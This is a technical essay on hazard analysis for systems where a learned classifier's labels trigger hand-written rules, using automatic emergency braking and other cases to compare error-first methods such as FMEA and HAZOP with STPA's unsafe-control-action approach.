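# Hazard analysis for systems in which learned classifiers trigger hand-written responses

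## How a classifier selects a hand-written response

Many automated systems combine a classifier, which is learned from examples, with a response policy, which people write. The classifier takes an input, such as a camera image, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, often with a score. The response policy is a set of rules that map labels, and sometimes their history, to actions. A robotaxi that classifies a collision and then either stops or pulls over has this structure. An LLM agent, a language model that operates software tools, also has it when written rules permit or block its tool calls. The interface between the two parts is everything that passes between them or that one assumes about the other: labels, scores, timing, memory and meaning.

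Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system can cause harm, ideally before it does. The people who train a classifier usually report how often its labels are right, but the harm depends on what the hand-written rules do when a label is wrong.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example. Sensors monitor the road ahead, and when a crash is imminent, the system brakes if the driver hasn't, or brakes harder if the driver has braked too gently. Twenty carmakers have now met a pledge to fit the system to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

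SMIRK is an open-source research system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes each step. When a radar detects an object ahead, a short program calculates how soon the car would hit it. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the image passes both checks, the car brakes fully. The car slows, and the camera takes another picture a tenth of a second later. The classifier's last label has therefore helped produce its next input. This cycle of sensing, classifying, responding and changing the scene is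 called a closed loop.

The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label. In SMIRK, an object that scores 0.448 or more counts as a pedestrian. A lower threshold would catch more pedestrians but raise more false alarms. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448 using about 28,000 validation images, to limit false positives to roughly one per thousand images. On new test images, the false-positive rate was two to four times that.

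### Counting a classifier's errors

A confusion matrix gives, for each true class, how often the classifier outputs each label. Take an invented classifier that labels a real pedestrian correctly in 90% of images and raises a false alarm in 1% of the images without one:

| Label | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "pedestrian" | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| "no pedestrian" | 0.10 | 0.99 |

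Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right, and it depends on how common pedestrians are. If half of all images contain one, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) defines precision from the rates in the matrix, which gives the same figure. If only one image in a thousand contains a pedestrian, false alarms far outnumber real detections and precision drops to about 8%.

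Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is an even worse measure. With one pedestrian per thousand images, the invented classifier is 99.0% accurate, but a classifier that never outputs "pedestrian" would be 99.9% accurate despite missing every pedestrian.

Accuracy also treats every error as equally bad. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that maximising accuracy minimises the harm from errors in the special case where a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness).

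A team can set a threshold better if someone is willing to say how bad each kind of error is. The two errors can be given weights that add up to 1, *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss. For a calibrated score, meaning that about 30% of the objects scored 0.3 really are pedestrians, Flores and colleagues give *c* as the threshold that minimizes the expected weighted error. Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore set the threshold at 0.01. SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 would imply that a missed pedestrian is only about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely not what its designers think. They worked from a limit on false alarms, and the network's scores need not be calibrated. But the comparison suggests that a team can easily settle how much weight a miss gets without ever discussing it.

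### What an error costs

A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent, such as an injury or the disclosure of private data. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in unfavourable surroundings. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is emergency braking without cause. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and they saw no chance for the driver to counteract it. It is a nuisance on an empty road but may cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.

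Classifier errors and hazards do not match one to one. SMIRK's tests count a detection as a false positive when the box that the network draws overlaps too little with the correct box. If the network detects a distant child but places the box badly, the tests therefore count an error, even though braking would be right. A loss can also occur when the labels are correct. In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the car's speed before impact.

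When a wrong label does matter, the response policy determines how much. In an example from Badithela and colleagues, a car approaches a pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The controller takes each label as true. It works towards a stop on "pedestrian", slows the car to a crawl on "object" and speeds up on "empty". If the classifier labels a pedestrian as an object, the car still slows and can stop if a later label is right, but if it labels the pavement as empty, the car accelerates towards the pedestrian. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Raising recall, as is usual in safety-critical work, does not always help either. In their results, higher recall came with lower precision, and the car stopped more often when no pedestrian was there.

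It is hard for the controller to avoid relying on the label. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, point out that decision-making software has no other source against which to check its model of the world. When the label is wrong, rules that are correct as written can produce dangerous behaviour.

### Two rules for one classifier

Suppose the invented classifier gets five images, half a second's worth at SMIRK's rate, before it is too late to brake, and that its errors in different images are independent. Under Rule A, the car brakes if the classifier labels any of the five images "pedestrian". Under Rule B, the car brakes only after two consecutive "pedestrian" labels.

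Under Rule A, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian only if all five labels are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. On an empty road, the car brakes unnecessarily if any of the five labels is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

Rule B takes some counting. It misses the pedestrian whenever no two "pedestrian" labels are adjacent. Five images can produce 32 sequences of labels, and 13 of them have no adjacent pair:

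| "Pedestrian" labels | Sequences with no adjacent pair | Probability of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1⁵ | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ | 0.00045 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9² × 0.1³ | 0.00486 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9³ × 0.1² | 0.00729 |

Two labels can be arranged in ten ways across the five images, and in four of these they are adjacent. Three labels have no adjacent pair only when they fall on the first, third and fifth images, and four or five labels always include an adjacent pair. The sequences without an adjacent pair have a total probability of about 1.26%, which is the share of pedestrians Rule B misses. More than half of these misses come from the alternating sequence, in which the classifier is right in three of the five images but the car does not brake.

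The same 13 sequences also give the rate of false braking, with 0.01 replacing 0.9 and 0.99 replacing 0.1. Their probabilities then add up to 0.9996, so the car brakes in about 0.04% of empty windows.

| Per 100,000 windows of each kind | Pedestrian present, no braking | No pedestrian, braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 1 | 4,901 |
| Rule B | 1,261 | 40 |

Both rows use the same classifier, with the same accuracy, precision and recall per image. Which rule is safer depends on how common pedestrians are and how much worse a miss is than a false braking. Compared with Rule B, Rule A prevents 0.0126 misses per window with a pedestrian and adds 0.0486 false brakings per window without one. If half the windows contain a pedestrian, Rule A is the better choice when a miss is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a false braking. If one window in a thousand contains a pedestrian, a miss has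 to be nearly 3,900 times as bad. SMIRK's radar test also affects this comparison, because it passes on only objects that the car is about to hit and so changes how common pedestrians are among the images that the classifier receives.

Measurements of SMIRK show the same trade-off. Its second network is a runtime guard, a check during operation that rejects an output or switches to a fallback. Like Rule B, it makes braking harder to trigger. On the independent test images within 80 metres, the guard cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 involved one simulated figure, a male construction worker. Once the guard rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly and will not brake for it, even if it is later correctly labelled as a pedestrian.

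The designers themselves required that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the classifier miss a pedestrian at most once. With the guard on, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses. This exceeds the 1% the requirement allows, but the paper's results table uses a limit of 3% and lists the result as a pass.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image is often still there a tenth of a second later. Without the guard, SMIRK's network missed 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images. If those misses were scattered at random, about three five-image windows would contain two or more of them, but Borg and colleagues counted 201 such windows. In the extreme case where all five images always get the same label, Rule A and Rule B are equivalent, and each misses one pedestrian in ten and brakes falsely in 1% of empty windows.

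Even if people knew a classifier's error rates exactly, they would still disagree about how bad each kind of error is. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), settled such a dispute in 2024 when it made automatic emergency braking compulsory. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a carmakers' group asked it to require cars to avoid pedestrians completely only at speeds up to 30 km/h, and to allow impacts at up to 25 km/h when cars were travelling faster than that. Systems could then delay braking until a detection was more certain, and would brake falsely less often. NHTSA refused because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

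NHTSA takes false braking seriously because it can cause rear-end crashes. The rule includes two tests in which the car must not brake appreciably, one over a steel plate lying in the road and one between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. NHTSA concedes that these are "by no means comprehensive". If Rule A's false alarms occurred at random, with one chance of a false alarm in each five-image window, a car using it would get through one window of each test about nine times in ten. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

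### Where to begin the analysis

Engineers disagree about where the search for hazards should start. Molloy and McDermid start from the classifier's errors. They list the ways perception can fail, such as missing an object or detecting one that is not there, and trace how each could contribute to a known hazard. This would quickly find Rule A's false braking and Rule B's misses. It is less likely to find the collision in which SMIRK's car hit a pedestrian after a correct label, because there is no wrong label to start from. Others therefore start from the control decisions, often using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and ask when braking, not braking or braking late would be dangerous, whatever the label was.

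A list of dangerous cases does not show how often they will occur. Badithela and colleagues use the classifier's confusion matrix and the controller to calculate the probability that the car meets its safety requirements. As in the two-rule example, the result is only as good as the error rates and the independence assumption that go into it. Changing the architecture may also be better than choosing carefully between Rule A and Rule B. For example, a car could brake gently on the first "pedestrian" label and fully on the second, which would make a false alarm less harmful and still give a real pedestrian an early response.

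## View one: start from the classifier's errors

A classifier can go wrong in only a few ways. It can miss something, report something that isn't there, choose the wrong class, report too late or keep changing its label. Engineers can list these errors before the car or robot exists, measure most of them on test data, and assign each to a team that can reduce it. That is much harder with a hazard such as "the car is too close to a pedestrian", which depends on several teams' work. The first view therefore starts from the errors and traces each one to its effects. It also lets engineers keep methods they have used for decades.

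### Failure tables and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts fill in a table where each row lists a component, one way it can fail, the likely causes and the effect on the system. They then rank the rows, usually by multiplying scores for how likely the failure is, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect in time.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) apply FMEA to a traffic-sign classifier. Their table has eight rows, including a wrong class, no output, slow processing and a blocked camera. They examine the wrong class most closely, rating each possible confusion between two signs as 0 (no danger), 1 (minor) or 2 (possibly a serious accident). They count a level 2 error as ten times as bad as a level 1 error. To get a risk score, they multiply each confusion's severity score by its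 frequency in the confusion matrix and add the results.

Scoring errors by risk improves on measuring accuracy alone. Gao and colleagues combined three networks' votes on each sign and tried several ways of weighting them. On about 6,300 test images, the most accurate version labelled 98.50% correctly but made 13 serious and 42 minor errors. A version with weights based on the risk scores was slightly less accurate, at 98.40%, but made 11 serious and 24 minor errors.

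The severity ratings are weak because each one is a guess about the response policy. Gao and colleagues rate misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 as serious, and misreading it as "go right" as harmless. But a car that turns right without stopping could hit someone. Whether it does depends on its driving rules and on the traffic, and neither appears in the table.

A fault tree starts instead from a hazard and works back to the events that could cause it, alone or in combination. Engineers can use the tree to divide an acceptable level of risk among the components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 camera images, and a hand-written rule confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

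The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If errors in different images are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this target. Pai sets the limit at 10%, the same miss rate as the invented pedestrian classifier. The rule fails only when the network misses the sign in at least seven of the 12 images, which has a probability of about 5 in 100,000 at a 10% miss rate.

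The view works best here because it turns an aircraft safety target into a number that a machine-learning team can test. That number also depends on the rule. If the rule required seven detections instead of six, the same network would miss about 5 signs in 10,000, and the system would fail its target.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement, though not for checking that a system meets it. In the extreme case, where all images of a sign get the same label, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai also requires developers to test real image sequences against the original target, which would expose this problem. A team given only the 10% figure could pass its own test with an unsafe system.

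The tree also omits false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work, and logic errors in conventional software, which Pai excludes by aviation convention. Aviation engineers control those logic errors through a strict development process instead of assigning them a probability. The tree therefore assigns a probability to the network's errors but not to mistakes in the hand-written alerting rules.

### Guide words for a lane-keeping system

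The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to examine flows through pipes. A team takes each flow, applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what would happen. In a computer system, the flows consist of information. Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, reinterpreted the guide words for perception. Applied to a "pedestrian" label, five of their ten words cover the basic errors:

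| Error | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | No or not | No label for a real pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| Extra | As well as | A label where nobody is there | The car brakes and is hit from behind |
| Wrong class | Other than | "Object" instead of "pedestrian" | The car slows but does not stop |
| Late | Late | The right label, but too close to the pedestrian | The car brakes but still hits the pedestrian |
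| Unstable | Intermittent | The label comes and goes | Rule B never gets two detections in a row |

In 2022, Molloy and McDermid applied their guide words to a generic design for an automated lane-keeping system, which steers the car and controls its speed. Their tables cover camera-based lane centring and radar-based cruise control, emergency braking and collision warning. For each function, they list the quantities it relies on, apply the guide words that make sense, and record the hazard, its possible causes and its consequences on a motorway, an A road and an urban street.

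An analysis of the six quantities that lane centring relies on found 26 deviations. If the software classifies the hard shoulder as drivable, the car may drive on it. In town, the same error may put the car in a cycle lane or on the pavement. If the software reports a bend ahead as sharper than it is, the car slows too much and traffic builds up behind it. If it reports the bend as gentler than it is, the car may cross into oncoming traffic.

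Some entries lead directly to a requirement. A forward-facing radar cannot detect a car at a negative distance, so the software should reject such a reading. This requirement is worth writing down even if it seems obvious. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

But tracing effects by hand is error-prone. In one of their entries on emergency braking, a radar that overstates the distance to the vehicle ahead makes the car brake too early, which may frustrate the driver. A later entry lists the same error as a cause of late braking and a collision. The later entry must be right, because overstating the distance delays braking. Simulation can catch such mistakes. Bombarda and Conti (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, simulated 13 faults in an electric bicycle, and the results for five differed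 from what the engineers had expected.

Molloy and McDermid acknowledge several gaps. They analyse one type of sensor at a time, but real cars usually combine several. They don't distinguish between operating modes, although an error in relative speed has different effects when a car is pulling away than when it is cruising. They also leave out failures that affect several components at once. They suspect that some of the guide words overlap. They had only begun to try the method on a real machine, a small delivery robot.

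### HILLS and the underwater vehicle

The York tables list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause of every lane-centring deviation, which gives a machine-learning team little to work on. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) looks for earlier causes in how people collect the data and train the model. It applies its method, HILLS, to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock.

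HILLS divides the analysis into three levels. The top level covers the whole system, including the user, the hardware and data transmission. The middle level covers the work of producing the model, such as collecting and labelling data, and the bottom level covers the layers inside the network. Qi and colleagues examine 11 elements across these levels and add five guide words to the traditional ones: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

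At the top level, Qi and colleagues found that if the camera sends no data, the vehicle may take no action and the current may push it off course. Their remedies include a second guidance system that uses sound, and keeping a safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. At the middle level, people may label images wrongly or an attacker may poison the training data. At the bottom level, poor settings may cause the network to discard useful information from an image. They call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because these cause harm only through the rest of the system.

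One remedy for bad labels is to keep the classifier's reliability on critical objects above "X", but Qi and colleagues give no value for X. Finding one with Pai's calculation requires the rule that acts on the detections, which HILLS leaves out because the case study covers only perception and not the planning of the vehicle's path. Analysts can use HILLS to trace an erratic path back to a mislabelled image, but not to work out which wrong detections the path planner would tolerate.

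Qi and colleagues also admit that the choice of guide words is subjective. Their way of linking two problems at different levels works only when the analysts have used the same guide word for both. They suggest using a Bayesian network to attach probabilities to the links, but the probabilities in their example are only illustrative.

Both studies propose methods but do not test whether the methods prevent accidents. Later work extends the same ideas. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies FMEA to an 11-step process for developing a model, beginning with requests for data. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the guide words of SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, to a medical robot's decisions and movements as well as its sensing. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA and HAZOP among its strategies for systems built on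 language models.

### Hazards without a fault

Engineers originally used these methods for things that malfunction. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. But a network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be running exactly as its developers built it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that it deals with two kinds of shortcoming. A component may perform too poorly, as when a detector misses too many obstacles, or the specification may be inadequate, as when a rule brakes too gently in some situation. The shortcoming causes harm only under certain conditions, such as bad weather or an unusual-looking obstacle. Engineers have to look for these triggering conditions, estimate the risk and compare it with a limit they have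 set. Since a bad rule counts as an inadequate specification, the standard covers the response policy as well as the classifier.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe how it supplements the two older standards in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, link each one to dataset requirements, test the component alone and inside the larger system, and monitor it after release. Abbaspour and colleagues list FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP as suitable for the safety analysis, along with STPA, which starts from control decisions. A team can therefore follow the standard without starting from errors.

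Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, also warn against ignoring components that ISO 26262 rates as low in criticality. The rating combines how severe an accident could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily people can control it. Low-risk combinations get the rating QM, for "quality management", which many engineers take to mean the component is irrelevant to safety.

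Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, and the component wrongly classifies that road as suitable. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They judge that the injuries could be severe and that a driver could normally prevent the crash. Because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible, the function gets a QM rating under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires engineers to assess the remaining risk, because neither the severity nor the difficulty of control is zero.

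I find no measurement behind this

 example: Abbaspour and colleagues simply assume that the remaining risk is too high. It shows that a QM rating can hide a hazard, but not how often this happens.

Their proposed requirements also show how hard it is to control a hazard by limiting errors. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five scores per second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 wrong scores. If a run of wrong scores counts as one false classification, all 1,800 could come in a row, and the component would meet both requirements even if the driver's hands were off the wheel for those six minutes.

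### Context and correct labels

How dangerous an error is depends on its context. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a detector that misses a vehicle, which may be hazardous if the vehicle is close but benign if it is far away. An error table therefore needs to include context, which makes it grow quickly. A classifier with ten labels has 90 possible confusions. Three types of road, three distances and two operating modes turn these into 1,620 cases, even without weather or the order in which errors occur.

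In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins, also at York, describes an analysis that applied seven guide words to 24 functions of a lane-centring system and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. Hawkins considers FMEA and checklists not particularly effective for self-driving cars, mainly because there are so many different driving situations.

Molloy and McDermid foresee this "combinatorial explosion" and reply that analysts can work at a coarser level and skip guide words that only repeat earlier results. They also expect carmakers to reuse analyses, as aircraft makers do. The aviation industry keeps lists of known hazards for standard functions and adds to them when a design changes. For example, the Airbus A380's steerable landing gear added the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. Reuse should work well for functions that vary little between products.

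Czarnecki and Kuwajima do better by grouping errors into patterns. A car can make up for one missed detection by braking harder afterwards, but not for a long series of them, so analysts can describe the dangerous cases by the total time the detector misses an obstacle. Grouping also simplifies the analysis of Pai's system. Twelve images can produce 4,096 sequences of hits and misses, but the confirmation rule fails in exactly those with fewer than six hits. Analysts can find such a pattern only if they know the response policy.

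A more serious problem for this view is that hazards can arise even when the label is correct. A table of classifier errors has no row for SMIRK's collision after a correct label, or for its guard's lasting rejections. Molloy and McDermid deliberately leave bad decision rules out of their study. Even when they apply "late" and "not" to the braking command itself, they list only wrong or missing measurements as causes, never a bad braking rule.

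A rule can also make a classifier's error much worse. Before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Molloy and McDermid point out that the software also discarded its record of her previous movements each time the label changed, which made it harder to predict where she was going. An analyst could correctly describe the classification error as intermittent and count the label changes without discovering that rule.

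Defenders of the view can extend the guide words to the response policy. Hawkins lists words for planning, such as "conflicting", and for action, such as "absent" and "too small". Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further by first asking whether the car's specified behaviour is safe and which departures from it would be dangerous, such as braking too little. They then work back to the patterns of error that could cause those departures. This closes much of the gap, but the analysis then starts from the car's behaviour rather than the classifier's errors.

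## View two: start from unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety analysis should start from what the whole system does, because a system can be dangerous even when every part works. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she writes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Analysts who use her method, STPA, first work out which commands would be dangerous, and in which situations. They then look for causes, including ones that don't involve a faulty part.

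### Accidents in which nothing fails

One of Leveson's main examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The legs also normally produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggest that nobody wrote the false signals into the software's requirements because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. Its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

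Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, which can happen when no part has failed. By her definition, a part fails only when it does not meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. Similarly, a classifier required to find 90% of pedestrians can miss one in ten without failing. If the response policy then follows its rules, the car can hit someone even though every part has met its requirements.

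The rules may also be the problem. *An STPA Primer* (2013) points out that perfectly reliable software can still be unsafe if its requirements specify unsafe behaviour. SMIRK's guard, whose rejections are permanent, is an example.

Leveson also objects to testing parts separately and then combining the results. This method works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and there are no feedback loops between them. Emergency braking is a feedback loop, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

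### The control loop and the process model

In STPA, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to the thing it controls and receives feedback from sensors. It contains a process model, which is its current picture of that thing, and a control algorithm, which uses that picture to choose commands. A thermostat's process model holds the room and target temperatures, and its algorithm turns on the heating when the first is below the second. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model beliefs, even when the controller is software, because the algorithm acts on them whether or not they are true.

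Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, uses this loop to explain an accident in Warsaw involving an Airbus A320. The A320's thrust reversers slow the aircraft after landing, and its software blocks them during flight. When the aircraft landed on a wet runway, its wheels skimmed over the water and the sensors did not register a landing, so the software's process model still had the aircraft in flight. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust. The software blocked the command, which would have been correct in flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

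A classifier's label is feedback of the same kind. If the classifier labels a pedestrian "other", the process model wrongly represents the pedestrian as a harmless object, and a sensible rule for harmless objects does not apply the brakes.

The process model can also be wrong when the classifier's label is correct. Leveson and Thomas list four causes of a wrong process model, of which a confusion matrix measures only the first: the feedback is wrong, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or not at all, or the designers never provided it.

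Analysts have to decide where the classifier belongs in this loop. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) cites a published analysis of a low-speed automated vehicle that places the obstacle classifier inside the controller. The example below treats the classifier as part of the sensing instead, which keeps the learned part separate from the hand-written rules.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

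Take an invented emergency-braking system. Ten times a second, its classifier labels the object ahead "pedestrian", "vehicle" or "other". A radar measures how soon the car will hit the object, and the response policy applies once that time is below 2.5 seconds:

| Label | Response |
| --- | --- |
| "pedestrian" | Brake fully after two such labels in a row |
| "vehicle" | Warn the driver, then brake fully after one second of unbroken "vehicle" labels if the driver has not braked |
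| "other" | None; release the brakes if they are on |

The policy looks reasonable, but it has several flaws that an analysis ought to find.

The first step of STPA is to name the losses and hazards. Here the losses are injury to anyone inside or outside the car, and damage to vehicles. Two hazards can lead to them:

- H1: the car is too close to a person or solid object in its path to stop in time.
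- H2: the car slows so sharply that a vehicle behind it cannot stop in time.

Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe the state of the whole system without naming any component. They would therefore reject "missed pedestrian", which Borg and colleagues listed as a hazard for SMIRK. A missed pedestrian is one possible cause of H1, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard may never look for the other causes.

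Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the car must keep enough distance to stop". They also write constraints for what the system must do if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if someone steps out too close for the car to stop, the system must still brake to reduce the speed of the impact.

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The driver is at the top and can brake, steer or switch the system off. The response policy is below the driver and commands the brakes. The brakes and the car are below the policy. Labels, radar readings and the position of the brake pedal travel up to the policy.

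Analysts check that the feedback is sufficient by working backwards from each controller's responsibilities. The policy has to brake for people, so its process model must record whether a person is ahead, and some feedback must supply that information. The policy also has to give the driver a chance to act, so it needs feedback on whether the driver is braking.

The warning is harder to classify. The policy issues it like a command, but it counts as feedback because it goes up to the driver, who has authority over the system. Leveson and Thomas say confusing the two rarely affects the results, because analysts look at missing and late feedback in the fourth step anyway.

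### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and full braking provides an example of each:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The policy does not command full braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | H1 |
| Given | The policy commands full braking when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind | H2 |
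| Mistimed | The policy commands full braking too late to stop before a person or solid object in the car's path | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The policy releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian | H1 |

The last one is easy to overlook. Under the invented policy, a single "other" label releases the brakes. Hard braking tips a car forward and shifts the camera's view, which might cause the classifier to output "other" wrongly and end the braking.

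The four entries describe the true situation, not the label the classifier gave it. Leveson and Thomas require this because a false belief is a cause, and causes belong in the fourth step. The entry "The policy brakes late when the classifier has labelled a pedestrian wrongly" would be a mistake because it would leave out late braking after a correct label.

A list like this depends on the analyst thinking of the right situations. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, makes the search more systematic. The analyst picks the variables that matter, combines their values in a table, and asks of each combination whether giving the command would be hazardous, and whether withholding it would be. With two variables, the table for full braking is short:

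| In the car's path | Traffic close behind | Braking fully | Not braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person or solid object | No | Safe | Hazardous |
| Person or solid object | Yes | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| Nothing | No | Safe | Safe |
| Nothing | Yes | Hazardous | Safe |

In the second row, both choices are hazardous, so even a perfect classifier would not help. Thomas found a similar conflict in a controller for train doors. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors may injure passengers and keeping them closed may trap them. He suggests letting passengers move to another carriage while the train brakes. For the car, the policy writers have to decide which hazard takes priority, or find a way to brake earlier and less sharply.

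Thomas also derives a simple check of the controller's process model from such tables. The model needs at least the variables and values in the table, because a controller can avoid a hazardous situation only if its model can represent that situation. The invented car has no sensor facing backwards, so it cannot distinguish the first row from the second.

The same check applies to the labels. A cow and a plastic bag are both labeled "other", and the policy ignores both, although hitting a cow at speed could kill the driver. The team needs another label or a different rule, and it can discover this before collecting any images. More training images would not solve the problem, because a classifier that labels the cow "other" is already right.

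The classifier also has no output for "unknown". *Engineering a Safer World* describes a safety interlock that cuts power to dangerous equipment when someone opens its door. Leveson words the constraint as "off when the door is not closed", because "off when the door is open" would leave out the case where the door's position is unknown. In the invented car, the classifier probably labels an object it cannot recognise as "other", which the policy treats as harmless.

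### Loss scenarios and testable requirements

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could occur. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "sensor failure", because this turns the analysis back into FMEA. A loss scenario has to describe how the causes combine. This is hard to do consistently in practice. Many of the loss scenarios in Berger's worked example of an autonomous vehicle on an industrial site are single causes, such as "failure in the tag sensors".

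The third unsafe control action, braking too late, can't be tested until "too late" is given a number. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. If the object ahead is stationary, the car must start braking at least *v*/2*a* seconds before it would hit the object at its current speed. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), that is about 1.6 seconds on a dry road where the car can slow at 8 m/s², and 2.5 seconds on a wet road where it can slow at only 5 m/s². These figures ignore the short time that brakes take to reach full force.

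In one scenario, the classifier labels a man pushing a bicycle across a dry road "other" until he is 20 metres away, because few of its training images show people pushing bicycles. At 90 km/h, the impact is then 0.8 seconds away. The requirement should set a deadline. In recorded approaches at this speed to people with bicycles, prams or wheelchairs, the label must be "pedestrian" from at least 1.7 seconds before impact, which leaves time for the second label. A classifier with excellent recall over all images could still fail this test if its few misses fall within those 1.7 seconds.

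In another scenario, the fault is entirely in the policy. The classifier is right from the first image, but the car is travelling at 110 km/h on a wet road and needs about 3.1 seconds to stop, and the policy does nothing until 2.5 seconds before impact. The threshold must therefore depend on the car's speed and the grip of the road. Engineers can test this in a simulator by feeding the policy correct labels at many speeds and levels of grip, without running the neural network.

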